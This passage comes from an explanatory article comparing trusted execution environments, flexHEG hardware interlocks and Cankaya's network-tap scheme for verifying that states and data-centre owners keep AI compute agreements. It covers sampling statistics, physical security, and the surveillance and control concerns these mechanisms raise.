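They prefer to start with the network card, which other companies can replace. This version might be ready in two to four years if it is easy to integrate. But commands from the server's own CPU and NVLink traffic between neighbouring GPUs don't pass through the network card. To monitor these, the card would have to read the GPU's memory over PCIe, and a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads. NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocks such reads by outside devices, so the two systems couldn't work together without changes.

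Maintenance is another difficulty. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open enclosures that often, an owner could disguise tampering as repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so it can stay shut. They concede that state attackers can probably break the best enclosures available today, but perhaps not thousands of them in secret.

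### Network taps: checking without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya argues that rival states should give up looking for a chip they can both trust. A TEE depends on a single chain of trust, from the manufacturer's key to the signed report, and commercial vendors are unlikely to withstand a foreign government's attacks or their own government's demands. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

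In Cankaya's system, each side trusts only the chips it has made itself, and the two sides check each other's results. The verifier records network traffic and recomputes a small part of the work later:

1. A group of AI servers has a single monitored connection to the outside. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, copies the light on this connection to a network tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A second splitter gives the owner a copy of this output, so the owner can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap hasn't leaked anything else.
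3. The owner stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and records which job each part belongs to.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The owner must enter the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the same data centre.
5. At least three computers, trusted respectively by the owner, the verifier and a third party, check the data against the hashes. They then rerun the declared computation.
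6. The computers compare their conclusions and release a minimal result, such as a confirmation that the job was in order. A disagreement blocks the result and starts an investigation.

The hashes act as commitments. Once the verifier has them, the owner can't replace a forbidden job with a harmless one, because the harmless data would give different hashes.

Rerunning a large model requires fast AI chips, which neither side may be able to trust. Cankaya solves this by giving the chip the inputs but not the answer the owner declared. A small trusted computer then compares the two answers. A sabotaged chip can't copy an answer it wasn't given, so it has to do the computation.

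The rerun must also give exactly the same output. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The owner therefore has to record the type of GPU, the software versions, how the GPUs shared the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated an exact rerun for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

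Such a match shows that the declared model produces the recorded output when given the declared input. It doesn't identify the firmware or prove which instructions the original GPU executed, but a verifier who can reproduce the output has little need to know either.

### How many samples are enough

If a fraction p of all records breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random records, the chance of finding at least one violation is

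1 − (1 − p)^n

provided that every check of a bad record exposes it.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are violations | Chance of detection if 0.1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,000 checks work equally well for a small data centre and a huge one. But a small percentage can still be a large number of requests. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 GPUs answer 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of these would be 17 million.

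If an owner made only 10,000 forbidden requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would have a 0.18% chance of catching the owner on any one day and about a 47% chance over a year. Sampling is therefore well suited to finding a secret training run, which needs a large share of the chips for a long time, but poor at finding a few dangerous requests, such as questions about building a weapon.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it, could eventually replace the isolated computers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts them with TEEs, which are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor. An existing system takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow to prove every request, but Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs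 a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that violations made up less than 0.028% of requests.

### Guards, inspections and hidden connections

Cankaya's system relies on physical security instead of trust in chips. Guards or cameras monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors check for suspicious radio and sound signals, and both sides monitor the perimeter and the taps' cables. Inspectors randomly sample the optical parts, which have no logic that could hide sabotage, and may send the samples to a laboratory.

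These measures are necessary because a hidden connection would bypass the taps. Cankaya doesn't expect to eliminate such connections, but aims to keep their capacity below a few kilobits per second by filtering power lines and jamming radio signals. The isolated computers need much stricter protection, because the verifier's hardware processes the owner's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter. These computers might fit in three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

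Training a model is harder to monitor than serving one. A group of a few hundred GPUs can serve a model without exchanging much data with the outside, so one tap is enough. The GPUs in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the monitored group may have to include the entire cluster. Otherwise, the verifier would need taps on internal connections that carry far more data.

Even honest owners will sometimes fail a check because of hardware faults or software bugs. If the verifier excuses every mismatch, cheats can pass off violations as malfunctions, but if it treats every mismatch as a breach, the agreement will collapse. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, a procedure Cankaya does not specify.

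### Comparing the three approaches

| | Existing TEEs | flexHEG | Network taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the owner's secrets | Good if the TEE holds | Good if the guarantee processor has no backdoor | Data stays on site, but the verifier's computers process some of it |
| Use with existing chips | Only those with a confidential mode | Possible with a new network card, with a weaker view | Possible in principle with any AI chip |
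| Hidden work on known chips | Not detected by the report alone | Recorded, if it passes through the interlock | Detectable if its traffic crosses a tap |
| Chips at secret sites | Not detected | Not detected, unless every chip has the system | Not detected |
| Extra cost | A few per cent for large models, a third or more for some small ones | Aim of 1–2%, or 5% if regulation requires it | Aim of less than 10%, ideally less than 1% |

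The costs for flexHEG and the taps are goals, and nobody has measured them on a full system.

None of the three can find a data centre that its owner hasn't declared. To find one, states would have to track chip sales, inspect sites and use satellite images and intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers such measures for AI accelerators but leaves out consumer GPUs. This gap is significant because Harack and colleagues consider the most powerful consumer GPUs nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

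Existing TEEs are the obvious starting point for a domestic regulator, because they are available now and the regulator may trust the chipmaker. Rival states have more reason to choose taps, even though taps require guards and inspections. Harack and colleagues think that equipment outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new on-chip mechanisms would take years. They also suggest using confidential computing and network monitoring in parallel, so that a cheater would have to defeat two independent systems.

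### Surveillance and control over the owner's chips

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could use such mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. Companies also fear that the mechanisms could expose their trade secrets.

Gloria Z replies that an auditor can check how software handles data without seeing the data. The same method could also help outsiders confirm that a government isn't using AI to spy on its citizens. This answer works well for rules about a process, such as running an approved filter, but less well for rules about what people may ask, because a program then has to read their conversations and somebody has to decide what it looks for.

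This objection applies more directly to Cankaya's system, in which AI inspectors would read sampled conversations in plain text, although only the verdict would leave the isolated computers. The owner would also have to keep past traffic or be able to reproduce it. That conflicts with private AI services like Apple's and Meta's, where the companies promise to discard requests after answering them.

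Owners may also worry that somebody could switch off their chips. Petrie and colleagues keep the mechanism that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) likewise requires that the hardware keep its owner's trust and contain no hidden surveillance channel. However, the guarantee processor could block a chip that hasn't installed an update recently, for example within the past three months. Whoever approves the updates would then have power over the chip.

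Petrie and Aarne propose sharing this power by requiring a minimum number of parties to sign each update. If four out of five states had to sign, no state could impose a rule alone, but any two could block an urgent security fix. The designers could also guarantee a basic level of use that no update can take away, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in that part without the owner's cooperation.

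Manufacturers could gain power too. They would have to sign most firmware changes, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a company like NVIDIA might use the mechanisms to enforce its own terms, for instance against customers who train AI on gaming GPUs. They present this as an incentive for manufacturers to take part, but customers could reasonably object to such limits on products they have bought. An open guarantee processor with several independent signers would reduce the manufacturer's control, and network taps largely avoid it.

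### What exists as of late 2026

Only the TEE approach has products in wide use, and companies built them to protect privacy rather than to verify treaties. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption in detail. No accelerator with a complete interlock and enclosure is known to be in operation.

Many parts of the tap system are already on the market. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. But Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic as the design requires. Researchers at Rice University have used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Nobody has yet built one with fixed circuits, which would be harder to sabotage.

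The engineering company Amodo Design is studying taps for AI data centres and has run first tests of verifiably wiping a machine's memory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but the gateway is still a schematic design. Engineers have yet to test a complete system against attackers who try to run undeclared work and smuggle out the results.
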